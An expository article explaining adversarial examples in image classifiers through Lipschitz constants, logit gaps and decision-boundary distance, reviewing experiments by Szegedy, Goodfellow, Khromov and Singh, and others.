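# Why Continuous Neural Networks Behave Almost Discontinuously

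## Continuity, steepness and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function that maps the pixel values of an image to a class, such as "bus" or "ostrich". An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make the classifier get it wrong, although a person would still name it correctly and often cannot see the change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first documented the effect in deep image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They concluded that such networks learn input-output mappings that are "fairly discontinuous to a significant extent".

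The effect persists after more than a decade of research. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) describe a standard network that correctly labels 94.78% of ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its robust accuracy is 0%. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under every tested change up to a stated size, here 8/255 of the brightness range for any pixel value. Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there is still no consensus on the basic mechanism.

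Read literally, though, the 2013 phrase is wrong about everything in the network except its last step.

### Where a classifier jumps

A function f is continuous at an input x if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that all inputs within δ of x give outputs within ε of f(x). The definition doesn't limit how small δ can be, so a continuous function may need a δ a million times smaller than ε.

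A standard network alternates two operations. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b (a convolution is a special case). An activation function then acts on each number separately; the most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the rest alone. Both operations are continuous, and a chain of continuous functions is continuous however long it is. The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z₁, …, z_k into probabilities:

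p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_k))

Softmax is continuous too. The jump comes afterwards, when the classifier reports only the class with the highest logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where that class changes, and the two highest logits are equal there. As an input crosses the boundary, the logits change gradually, but the reported class switches abruptly, for example from "bus" to "ostrich".

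Szegedy and colleagues formally define the classifier as this map from pixels to labels, which is discontinuous for any classifier that uses more than one label. The surprise in 2013 was that the jumps lay only a barely visible change away from ordinary images.

### Measuring steepness

Saying more than "continuous" takes a number. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, so that

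‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every x and x′. The bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length unless another measure is named. A finite L implies continuity, since δ = ε/L always works. The reverse does not hold: x² is continuous, but its slope grows without limit. Dot-product self-attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind language models, behaves the same way, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, explain. It has a finite constant on any bounded set of inputs and none over all inputs.

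The local slope at an input is the largest rate at which the output can change there. Formally, it is the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, at that input. For a differentiable function, L is the least upper bound of the local slope over the whole input space. One steep spot is therefore enough to make L large, even if it lies in a region that contains no photographs.

Szegedy and colleagues bound L for a whole network by treating its layers one at a time. In a linear layer the added vector b cancels:

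‖(Wx + b) − (Wx′ + b)‖ = ‖W(x − x′)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖x − x′‖

Here ‖W‖ is the operator norm, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector, which equals its largest singular value. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so it contributes a factor of at most 1. The first layer turns an input distance d into at most L₁d, the second turns that into at most L₂L₁d, and so on through K layers:

L ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K

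They computed the factors for AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. The five convolutional layers have bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and the three fully connected layers have bounds of 3.12, 4 and 4. The product of these bounds is about 790,000. The max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch, have a factor of at most 1. The product leaves out the network's contrast-normalization layers, which have their own factor.

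### From steepness to distance

A Lipschitz constant yields a guarantee about how far an input lies from the decision boundary. Take a classifier with two classes and a single logit Φ(x), which picks one class when Φ is positive and the other when it is negative. Suppose some x′ gets the opposite label from x. Then Φ(x′) lies on the other side of zero, so the two values differ by at least |Φ(x)|. The Lipschitz constant allows them to differ by at most L · ‖x − x′‖. Putting the two together,

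‖x − x′‖ ≥ |Φ(x)| / L

The boundary distance is the size of the smallest input change that alters the predicted class. It is at least the absolute value of the logit divided by the Lipschitz constant.

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, state this result as a proposition about adversarial examples. An input x′ is an adversarial example to x with perturbation δ if it lies within δ of x, if a ground-truth classifier (in effect, a human) puts both in the same meaningful class, and if the trained classifier gets x right and x′ wrong. The guarantee rules out more than adversarial examples, because it excludes every change of label within the radius, including changes a human would agree with.

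With many classes, the logit gap, the difference between the highest and second-highest logits, takes the place of |Φ(x)|. An input change of length r can lower the top logit and raise the runner-up at the same time, which closes the gap by at most √2 · L · r. So the boundary distance is at least the gap divided by √2 · L. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves the result for a whole family of norms and shows that it can't be improved using the Lipschitz constant alone. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) credits the idea of dividing the gap by the constant to Tsuzuku and colleagues.

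For AlexNet, the guarantee is almost useless. Suppose the logit gap at some photograph is 10, which makes the top class about 22,000 times as probable as the next. Dividing by √2 · 790,000 gives a safe radius of about 0.000009, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. The smallest edit a digital file can record, such as changing one pixel's red value by one step out of 255, is about 0.004, more than four hundred times larger. So although AlexNet is continuous, this bound does not guarantee that the top class stays the same after even that edit.

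Szegedy and colleagues warn that although small bounds rule out adversarial examples, large ones do not show that any exist. Part of the reason is that the product assumes the worst case in every layer at once. If one layer stretches its first coordinate by a factor of 10 and shrinks its second to a tenth, and the next layer does the opposite, each has norm 10 and the product bound is 100. But the two together leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Petersen and Zech point out that layer-by-layer bounds grow exponentially with depth and may be pessimistic, since the slopes near actual inputs can be far smaller. The next section covers measurements of those slopes in trained networks.

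A local version of the guarantee avoids some of this waste. It uses the steepest ratio of output change to input change between x and any other point in a ball of radius R around x. No adversarial example lies closer to x than the smaller of R and the logit divided by that ratio, and we can choose the R that makes this bound largest. However, finding the ratio can require an impractical amount of computation.

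Petersen and Zech also prove a result in the opposite direction. A ReLU network is exactly linear on each of many pieces of input space. If the piece around x is large enough and the human label does not change nearby, then an adversarial example exists at a distance just over |Φ(x)| divided by the local slope at x. Under those conditions, a small logit or a steep slope is enough to produce one.

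### Two senses of "nearly discontinuous"

"Almost discontinuous" can mean two things, and people often switch between them when arguing about causes. Transition sharpness is how quickly the output probabilities change as an input crosses the decision boundary. Boundary distance is how far an input has to move to reach that boundary. A photograph can be far from a boundary where the probabilities change abruptly, or very close to one where they shift gradually from 51% to 49%.

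Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 100 makes every logit 100 times larger, so the logits change 100 times as steeply with the input. The highest logit is still the highest, so the network makes the same decision on every input. The decision boundary and every input's distance from it therefore stay the same.

The rescaling changes the probabilities a great deal. With two classes and a logit gap of 0.1, softmax gives the leading class a probability of 52.5%. If a small change to the input moves it across the boundary, so that this class trails by 0.1, its probability falls to 47.5%. After the rescaling, the gaps are 10 and −10, and the same change lowers the probability from 99.995% to 0.005%, a drop that looks almost discontinuous on a graph.

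*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) gives the exact limit on this effect. Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 (many earlier papers had assumed 1), and multiplying its inputs by λ makes the constant λ/2. Multiplying them by 100 therefore raises the limit from 1/2 to 50.

The rescaling multiplies both the Lipschitz constant of the logits and the logit gap by 100, so it doesn't change the distance guarantee, which depends on their ratio. A large Lipschitz constant or a steep slope at an image is therefore not enough to judge how far the image is from the decision boundary unless we also know the logit gap there.

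The distance to the boundary can also change while the slope stays fixed. Let the input be a single number x and the logit be x − t, which has slope 1 everywhere. With t = 0.5, the inputs 0 and 1 are both 0.5 from the boundary. Raising t to 0.99 leaves the slope at 1 but puts the boundary 0.01 from the input 1.

Robust accuracy depends on boundary distance, because it counts the images that have no decision boundary within a given radius. How confident a network is in the wrong class just past the boundary depends on transition sharpness. The experiments that began the study of adversarial examples measured boundary distance.

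### The experiments of 2013

To find adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the shortest change r to an image x that would make the network give x + r a chosen wrong label, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, they minimized a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for the wrong label, using a standard numerical optimizer (L-BFGS) that respects the limits on pixel values, and searched for a weighting at which the label flipped. This search is approximate and may find a change longer than the shortest one, so such an attack gives an upper limit on boundary distance. The Lipschitz argument gives a lower limit, and for AlexNet the two are several orders of magnitude apart.

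The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. On AlexNet, the distortion, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples, or less than two steps on the usual 255-step scale. They printed a random selection of the altered photographs, all of which AlexNet labelled as ostriches. A car detector built on the features of a different network, which had about a billion parameters and had learned from unlabelled YouTube images, failed to recognize slightly altered pictures of cars.

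More systematic measurements come from MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. The last column of the table gives the average distortion needed to reduce a network's accuracy on its training images to 0%.

| Network | Test error | Average smallest distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear softmax, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
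| Linear softmax, very strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Sigmoid network, two layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Sigmoid network, two layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Softmax on autoencoder features | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Random changes are far less harmful than adversarial ones. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is larger than the adversarial distortion, caused no errors in the two sigmoid networks. At a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times the adversarial distortion, the digits are hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. The distance to the nearest boundary is a minimum over all directions, so it can be tiny even when a typical direction meets no boundary for a long way.

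None of the six classifiers in the table uses ReLU, and three have no hidden layers, yet the linear model with weak weight decay is about as fragile as the sigmoid networks. The cause of the boundary's closeness therefore cannot depend on depth or on one particular activation function. A later section discusses the explanation that a linear model suggests. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, did push the boundary away in the linear models, but it made them much less accurate. By the rescaling argument, shrinking all the weights and biases in proportion would not have moved the boundary, so weight decay must have changed their relative sizes.

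Adversarial examples also often transfer, meaning that examples built against one network fool another. How often this happens varies widely. Examples built against the linear model with medium weight decay fooled the weakly decayed one 87.1% of the time and the smaller sigmoid network 35.9% of the time. Examples built against that sigmoid network fooled the larger one only 6.6% of the time. Some of the paper's other figures are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem. For example, the strongly decayed linear model misclassified 24.8% of the autoencoder's adversarial examples, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images.

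To test whether transfer depends on shared training data, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained networks on each half. Examples built against a network from the first half caused 5.9% errors in a network of the same design from the second half, compared with 2.4% for Gaussian noise of similar size. The difference is small, but these examples lie only just across the first network's boundary, and there is little reason to expect another network's boundary to be in exactly the same place. When they enlarged the same changes to a distortion of 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. Networks with no training images in common therefore still have nearby boundaries in similar directions, so the effect is hard to dismiss as an accident of one training run or one sample of data.

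They also tried adding adversarial examples to the training data. A small network trained this way reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone and around 1.3% with dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. The test used ordinary images, so the lower error does not show that the network had become harder to fool.

### Pockets

Szegedy and colleagues offered a guess about how a network can handle unseen test images so well and still have an error next to nearly every one of them. Adversarial examples might form low-probability "pockets", so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet dense like the rational numbers among the reals, so that one lies close to virtually every image. They added that they had no deep understanding of how often such inputs occur.

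The comparison with the rational numbers cannot be literally correct, because the network is continuous. If the logit gap at a correctly classified image is positive, the label stays the same throughout some ball around that image, though the ball may be tiny, whereas every interval around a real number contains rationals. Likewise, if the network gives an adversarial example a wrong label with a positive gap, it gives the same label to a whole ball of neighbours. Adversarial examples therefore occupy regions with some volume, but the size of those regions remains open.

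In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) used noise to probe the size of adversarial regions. They built 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, two on MNIST and one on ImageNet, added random noise of increasring strength, and recorded the labels over 100 draws at each level. The noise needed to leave the adversarial region completely was considerably stronger than the distortion that had led into it, especially on ImageNet. The regions around the original images were even more stable. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), Gu and Rigazio also found adversarial regions to be relatively large in volume, and later work rejected the idea that adversarial examples occupy only small regions.

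*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) identifies a region of 10²⁸⁴ altered images around an MNIST image of a 5 and proves that the network classifies every one as a 3. Even so, the region is a tiny fraction of the roughly 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of that format, so random sampling would practically never land in it.

Salvatore and colleagues depart further from the view that adversarial examples occupy rare pockets. They started from random noise images and adjusted each until the network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% probability. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, these inputs spread over roughly 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas the natural images of a class spread over about 10 by the same measure. They argue that the region a network confidently classifies as "cat" extends through so much of image space that any picture of a dog or an aeroplane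 lies close to it. Their measure shows how many directions the samples vary in, not how much volume they fill, so the region could still be thin almost everywhere. The finding is also compatible with the resistance to random noise found in the 2013 experiments, since a region can pass near every photograph and still lie in a direction that noise almost never takes.

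## How steep trained networks are

The product of AlexNet's layer norms, about 790,000, is only an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. If the true constant were a thousand times smaller, the guaranteed distance to the decision boundary would be a thousand times larger. But computing the exact constant is impractical for large networks.

### Bounds in place of an exact value

The slope of a ReLU network on any one of its linear pieces is easy to compute. It is the norm of the product of the weight matrices, leaving out the units that output zero on that piece. The Lipschitz constant is the largest of these slopes. Each unit can be on or off, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

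Luo and colleagues report two results that make it unlikely that any fast method can avoid checking them all and still work in general. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Jordan and Dimakis showed in 2020 that even a good approximation can't be computed quickly if the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, is true. Both results concern the worst case, so exact computation is still possible for some small networks.

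For large networks, researchers bracket the constant instead:

max ‖J(x)‖ over sampled inputs x ≤ L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖

J(x) is the Jacobian at x, so the left side is the steepest local slope at any input in the sample. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked both bounds while training ordinary image classifiers. A lower bound can also be computed from pairs of inputs, by dividing the distance between two outputs by the distance between their inputs, but this ratio averages the slope along the line between the inputs and so smooths over steep spots. In a small network late in training, the lower bound was 8.8 when computed from pairs and 19.4 when computed from Jacobians.

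Calculating even the lower bound on all of ImageNet takes nearly as much computation as training the network, because there are about 1.2 million training images and the Jacobian for each has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. For their largest networks, Khromov and Singh therefore used random samples of images. They checked the sampling error on ResNet-18, a smaller network for which they had the slope at every training image. Samples of 200,000 images gave a maximum of 249 on average, about 10.5% below the maximum for the full set.

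### Which bound lies closer to the truth

For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with 50 layers, the upper and lower bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training. For a vision transformer, Khromov and Singh could report only a lower bound, because self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

To find where the true steepness falls between the bounds, they built a problem small enough to search thoroughly. They drew 45 points in the plane, 15 from each of three overlapping clusters, and trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units until it classified every point correctly. Then they computed the slope at a million points covering the square containing the data.

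| Estimate in the toy problem | Value |
|---|---|
| Steepest slope at the 45 training points | 135.8 |
| Steepest slope at a million points across the square | 144.2 |
| Product of layer norms | 389.1 |

The lower bound was 6% too low and the upper bound was 2.7 times too high. A search over a square twice as wide found nothing steeper. The steepest places lay near the decision boundary. The training points also lay near the boundary, so the slopes measured at those points came close to the maximum.

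The toy problem favours the lower bound, though. The clusters overlap, so some training points will sit next to points of another class. A million samples also cover a plane well, with about 1,000 points along each axis. The same density over inputs of 40 numbers would take 10¹²⁰ points.

In larger networks, Khromov and Singh could only search for steeper slopes in places where such slopes seemed likely. They took the 1,000 ImageNet training images with the steepest slopes in ResNet-18, averaged them in pairs, and measured the slopes at these blends. The slopes were steeper overall than those at the training images, but by less than a factor of two. In a small network, the estimate was still much closer to the lower bound than to the upper bound after they added test inputs and a million blends to the training inputs. They conclude that the lower bound describes the network's behaviour around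 the data far better than the upper bound does.

That conclusion is reasonable for the region sampled, but blends of training images only cover the space between those images, and a network could be much steeper elsewhere. Steep spots far from a photograph don't matter if an attacker can change it only slightly. But the lower bound cannot replace the upper one in the distance guarantee, because dividing the logit by too small a slope would give a radius too large to be safe.

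### Tighter upper bounds

Computing the norm of each layer's weight matrix W takes little compute. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by W and then by its transpose, rescaling it each time, turns the vector towards the direction that W stretches most. The bound on the network's steepness is loose because it multiplies the layer norms together.

SeqLip, a method by Virmaux and Scaman, accounts for the alignment between the output direction each layer amplifies most and the input direction the next layer amplifies most. The ReLU units between layers can improve this alignment by switching off coordinates that would otherwise cancel. But if the two directions are random and have many coordinates, even the best choice of units to switch off leaves an overlap of only 1/π, or about 0.32. If one direction dominated every layer and the directions were independent, the product bound would therefore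 be too large by a factor of π at every junction, or π⁴⁹ (about 10²⁴) for a plain chain of 50 layers. Directions in trained networks are not independent, so this only illustrates how modest misalignment at each junction can compound into a very large error.

Luo and colleagues review several other methods:

- Fast-Lip considers a ball around one input and works out which ReLU units stay on throughout it, which stay off, and which could do either. Only the undecided units leave the slope uncertain, so a smaller ball gives a tighter bound.
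- LipSDP uses the fact that the slope of an activation function stays within a known range, from 0 to 1 for ReLU. It turns this into constraints on all the layers together and solves a convex optimization problem for the smallest bound that the constraints allow.
- LipMIP treats each unit's on-or-off state as a variable in an integer program. It finds the exact constant of a ReLU network on a bounded region, but only for small networks and only when the size of a change is the sum of its absolute entries or the largest of them, not its Euclidean length.

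Methods that give stronger guarantees tend to need more computation. In 2026, Luo and colleagues still listed balancing tightness and scale as an open challenge. Khromov and Singh left it to future work to compare their lower bound with these tighter upper bounds.

### How steepness grows during training

Networks start out fairly flat and become steeper during training. Khromov and Singh showed this with networks of one hidden layer trained on MNIST1D, a dataset with 4,000 training examples of 40 numbers each. In one run, the steepest slope at a training input was 0.37 before training, 1.3 after 1,000 passes through the data, 9.9 after 10,000 and 19.4 after 50,000. The table gives the total growth, averaged over four runs.

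| Hidden units | Growth of lower bound | Growth of upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63-fold | 66-fold |
| 65,536 | 40-fold | 10-fold |

Some theories assume that very wide networks stay close to a linear approximation around their starting weights during training. Khromov and Singh take the 40-fold growth as evidence that even a network with 65,536 hidden units moves far from its initial state. They also saw growth when they trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy.

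After the early phase, the lower bound on the narrower network's slope rose roughly as the square root of training time, so four times as much training nearly doubled the bound. The growth rate for ResNet-50 was similar, although that estimate comes from only four checkpoints near the end of training.

Khromov and Singh link the growth to how far the weights move during training. Let C be the largest rate at which the output changes as the weights move. If training moves the weights a total distance D, the output at each input changes by at most C · D, so the difference between the outputs at two inputs grows by at most 2 · C · D. If the gradients have size at most B and the learning rate is at most η, then D is at most η · B · T after T steps. The difference therefore grows by at most 2 · C · η · B · T, a bound proportional to the number of steps.

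Khromov and Singh turn a difference between outputs into a slope by dividing it by the width of the region that contains the data. This limits only the average slope across the whole region, so the network could still be much steeper between two inputs that are very close together.

Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, makes the evolution of the constant during training a central question, because earlier research had concentrated on constraining the constant. The resulting theory, which Luo and colleagues summarize, treats training as a random process in continuous time. If K is the norm of one layer's weight matrix, then

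dK / K = (μ + κ) dt + λ · dB

The term μ measures how strongly the average gradient step pushes the weights in the direction that raises the norm, and it can be positive or negative. The term λ · dB is random fluctuation that averages to zero and arises because training usually computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples.

The same batch noise produces κ, which is never negative because noise that averages out in the weights can still increase the norm. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix has norm 1. Raising either diagonal entry by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 increases the norm to 1.1.

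Luo and colleagues conclude that the bound increases irreversibly. The equation alone does not guarantee this, because a negative μ can outweigh κ, for instance when weight decay shrinks the weights. The theory also assumes a small learning rate, and they note that training with small batches is still poorly understood.

The theory is also hard to use to explain steepness near real images because it describes the product of layer norms. Late in the training of ResNet-50, that product rose roughly as the seventh power of training time, while the steepest slope at the sampled images rose roughly as the square root. Explaining the product's growth may therefore do little to explain slopes at the data.

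### Steepness at adversarial inputs

If adversarial examples came from rare, exceptionally steep spots, slopes should be much higher at adversarial inputs than at ordinary ones. Khromov and Singh tested this on six convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They altered each training image with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps to raise the loss while keeping the total change within a set length, here 0.5. The last column of the table shows the largest ratio of output change to input change over a whole attack.

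| Network width | Steepest slope, original images | Steepest slope, altered images | Largest ratio over an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 140 | 118 |
| 7 | 634 | 658 | 507 |
| 10 | 756 | 739 | 601 |
| 20 | 172 | 173 | 141 |
| 30 | 124 | 129 | 103 |
| 40 | 106 | 102 | 87 |

The steepest slope rose slightly in three networks and fell slightly in the other three, though similar attacks on test images raised the loss considerably. In every network, at least one attack changed the output at an average rate of about 80% of the steepest slope at any original image. These networks can therefore be steep along the whole path of an attack, not just at isolated points.

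However, each slope in the table is a maximum over the whole training set. An attack could make the slope at a typical image much steeper without changing the maximum, and the table would not show the increase.

Khromov and Singh also measured slopes at inputs outside the training distribution, which they made by adding Gaussian noise to MNIST1D examples. The lower bound again changed little. Because these inputs were noisy versions of familiar ones, the result doesn't show how steep networks are in regions that don't resemble the data at all.

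### Setting the slope against the logit gap

These slopes alone don't determine how close an image is to the decision boundary, because the distance also depends on the logit. Suppose two networks, A and B, each choose between two classes by the sign of a single logit. At the same photograph both have a local slope of 100, but the logit is 40 in A and 2 in B. If the slope stays the same along the steepest direction, the boundary is 40/100 = 0.4 away in A and 2/100 = 0.02 away in B, so a change one-twentieth as large is enough to fool B.

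The 63-fold growth during training therefore doesn't show whether the boundary moved closer to the data, because Khromov and Singh did not measure logit gaps. If the gaps also grew 63-fold, as they would if training merely rescaled the logits, the boundary would be no closer. Khromov and Singh's measurements on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 also suggest that slope is a poor guide to how well a network handles a particular image. Misclassified images more often had steep slopes, but the correlation between slope and loss was only 0.03.

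Khromov and Singh found that applying softmax to the outputs shrank the lower bound dramatically. This doesn't show that the network changes its answers gently, because the slope of the probabilities also depends on how confident the network is. With two classes, the slope of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit. Where the logit is 10 and its slope is 100, the probability has a slope of only 0.0045. At the boundary, where p is one half, the same logit slope gives a probability slope of 25, more than 5,000 times as much. Training images mostly lie where the network is confident, so probability slopes measured there can miss a very sharp transition nearby.

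CLEVER, a method that Luo and colleagues credit to Weng and others, uses both slope and gap to estimate an image's distance from the decision boundary. For each class other than the predicted one, it divides the gap between the two classes' logits by the steepest slope of that gap within a ball around the image. The smallest result is the estimate. To find the steepest slope, CLEVER samples random points in the ball and uses extreme value statistics to extrapolate from the largest slopes it finds to the true maximum. Using the exact maximum would give the local version of the distance guarantee. Because CLEVER estimates the maximum from samples, its result is not guaranteed, and if the sampling misses a steep region, the network will appear harder to fool than it is.

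## How many small input changes add up

In the 2013 experiments on MNIST, a linear classifier with weak weight decay was about as easy to fool as networks with hidden layers, even though a linear function has the same slope everywhere and so never changes abruptly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that even a linear function can have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs, and that deep networks have them because they are too linear. Earlier speculation had attributed them to the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

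### The linear explanation

Suppose a classifier computes the output w · x, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Adding a change η to the input shifts the output by w · η, whatever the original image was. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε gets the largest shift by raising every value that has a positive weight and lowering every value that has a negative one. All the contributions then have the same sign:

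w · (ε sign(w)) = ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|)

For n inputs and weights of average size m, the shift is εmn. It grows with n, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

To compare image sizes fairly, we hold the slope fixed. Let all n weights have the same size and let w have length 1, so each weight is 1/√n or −1/√n. The shift is then ε√n. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most contributions cancel, and the typical shift is only ε however many inputs there are. The table uses ε = 8/255, the same limit as in the earlier CIFAR-10 test.

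| Number of inputs | Shift with chosen signs | Typical shift with random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 784 (MNIST) | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 1.7 | 0.03 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 12 | 0.03 |

This function has a slope of only 1. Changing 150,528 input values by 8/255 each moves the input a Euclidean distance of about 12, and the output moves by the same amount. The change looks small to a person because no single pixel changes much.

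Equal weights give the largest possible shift for a given slope. If one weight were 1 and all the others 0, the attacker could move the output by only 0.03, even with 150,528 inputs. The explanation therefore applies to classifiers that spread their weight over many pixels.

Goodfellow and colleagues also argue that a classifier should not respond to differences smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, since digital images discard them. But a linear classifier adds up the effects of all these differences. In what they call "accidental steganography", many tiny changes that line up with the classifier's weights can outweigh a much larger signal that doesn't.

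### An attack in one step

Deep networks are not linear, but their designers keep them close to it because this makes them easier to train. ReLU units are linear on each side of zero, and engineers tune sigmoid networks so that most units stay in the nearly straight middle of their curve. An attack designed for a linear function might therefore work on a deep network too. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues replaces the weights with the gradient of the training loss J with respect to the input:

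x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here y is the correct label. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient, so the attack needs far less computation than the search that Szegedy and colleagues ran for each image. For a linear classifier with two classes, the attack finds the most harmful change exactly. On a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, an ε of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The table gives results for other classifiers.

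| Classifier | Data | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Each unit of a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. A unit in a radial basis function (RBF) network responds strongly only to inputs near a particular point.

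These error rates are weak evidence about how close the inputs are to a decision boundary, because a change of 0.25 to every MNIST pixel is visible and about four times the average distortion that the 2013 search needed for the sigmoid networks. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, so people can still read the altered digits easily. They also changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, on one ImageNet photograph with a much smaller ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

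The high confidence of the wrong answers also fits the linear account. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 steadily along the attack direction, the maxout network's logits changed in straight segments. The label stayed wrong over a wide range of ε, and the predictions became more extreme as ε grew. Adversarial examples in that direction therefore occupy a continuous stretch rather than the fine "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues imagined.

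The RBF network still misclassified more than half of the altered digits, so its nonlinearity did not move the decision boundary too far away for the attack to cross. But its confidence averaged only 1.2% on these mistakes, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test images. Goodfellow and colleagues count this low confidence as resistance to adversarial examples, although it does not measure distance to the boundary. They also tried deeper networks with quadratic units, but every version nonlinear enough to resist the attack fitted its training data poorly.

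Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If different networks all resemble the linear classifier for the same task, they should be vulnerable in similar directions and give similar wrong answers. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues built adversarial examples against a maxout network and tested two other classifiers on them, a linear softmax model and an RBF network. When the softmax model and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%.

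The difference supports their hypothesis, but 54.3% is still far more agreement than random guessing among nine wrong digits would produce. They suggest this is because the RBF network also behaves partly like a linear one. Another possibility is that some digits look alike, which would make any two classifiers agree on many of their mistakes.

Averaging several networks did not help much either. A group of twelve maxout networks, trained with different random seeds, had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole group and still 87.9% when it targeted only one member.

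### Why random noise misses a nearby boundary

A network can withstand heavy noise and still fail under a small, well-chosen change because random signs mostly cancel. In n dimensions, a random change typically has only about 1/√n of its length along any given direction, or about 1/55 for 3,072 inputs. Noise five times as long as the distance to a flat boundary therefore typically moves the input only about a tenth of that distance towards or away from the boundary.

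Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, turn this into a bound. Let a flat boundary lie at distance r from an image, and draw random changes evenly from a ball of radius R. The probability that one of them crosses the boundary is at most

½ · (1 − r²/R²)^(n/2)

For n = 3,072 and noise up to five times the boundary distance, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. At ten times the distance, it is about one in ten million. The number of attempts needed to find an adversarial example with random noise could therefore grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

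They compared this prediction with trained networks. For each test image that an attack could make a network misclassify, they measured the length of the attack's change and then tried 2,000 random changes up to a fixed multiple of that length. The last three columns give the share of these images that the network also misclassified after at least one random change.

| Network and data | Images fooled by the attack | Noise up to 2× | Noise up to 5× | Noise up to 10× |
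|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes at a time | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Traffic signs, two classes at a time | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | – | – | 1.4% |

Noise was far less effective than the attack, especially on ImageNet, whose images have the most dimensions. But it succeeded more often than it would if the boundary were flat. In that case, with noise ten times as long as the attack, the chance that at least one of 2,000 attempts would succeed on a CIFAR-10 image is at most about 0.02%. The measured rate was 40.57%. The attack may have missed the shortest route to the boundary, which would mean the noise was more than ten times the true distance. The boundary may also curve around the images, so that noise can reach it from many sides.

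The effect also depends on how the noise is limited. Sutton and colleagues point out that if every pixel may change by a fixed amount, the Euclidean length of the noise grows as √n. In the equal-weights example, this growth exactly offsets the cancellation, so noise of a given size per pixel moves the output by the same small amount whatever n is.

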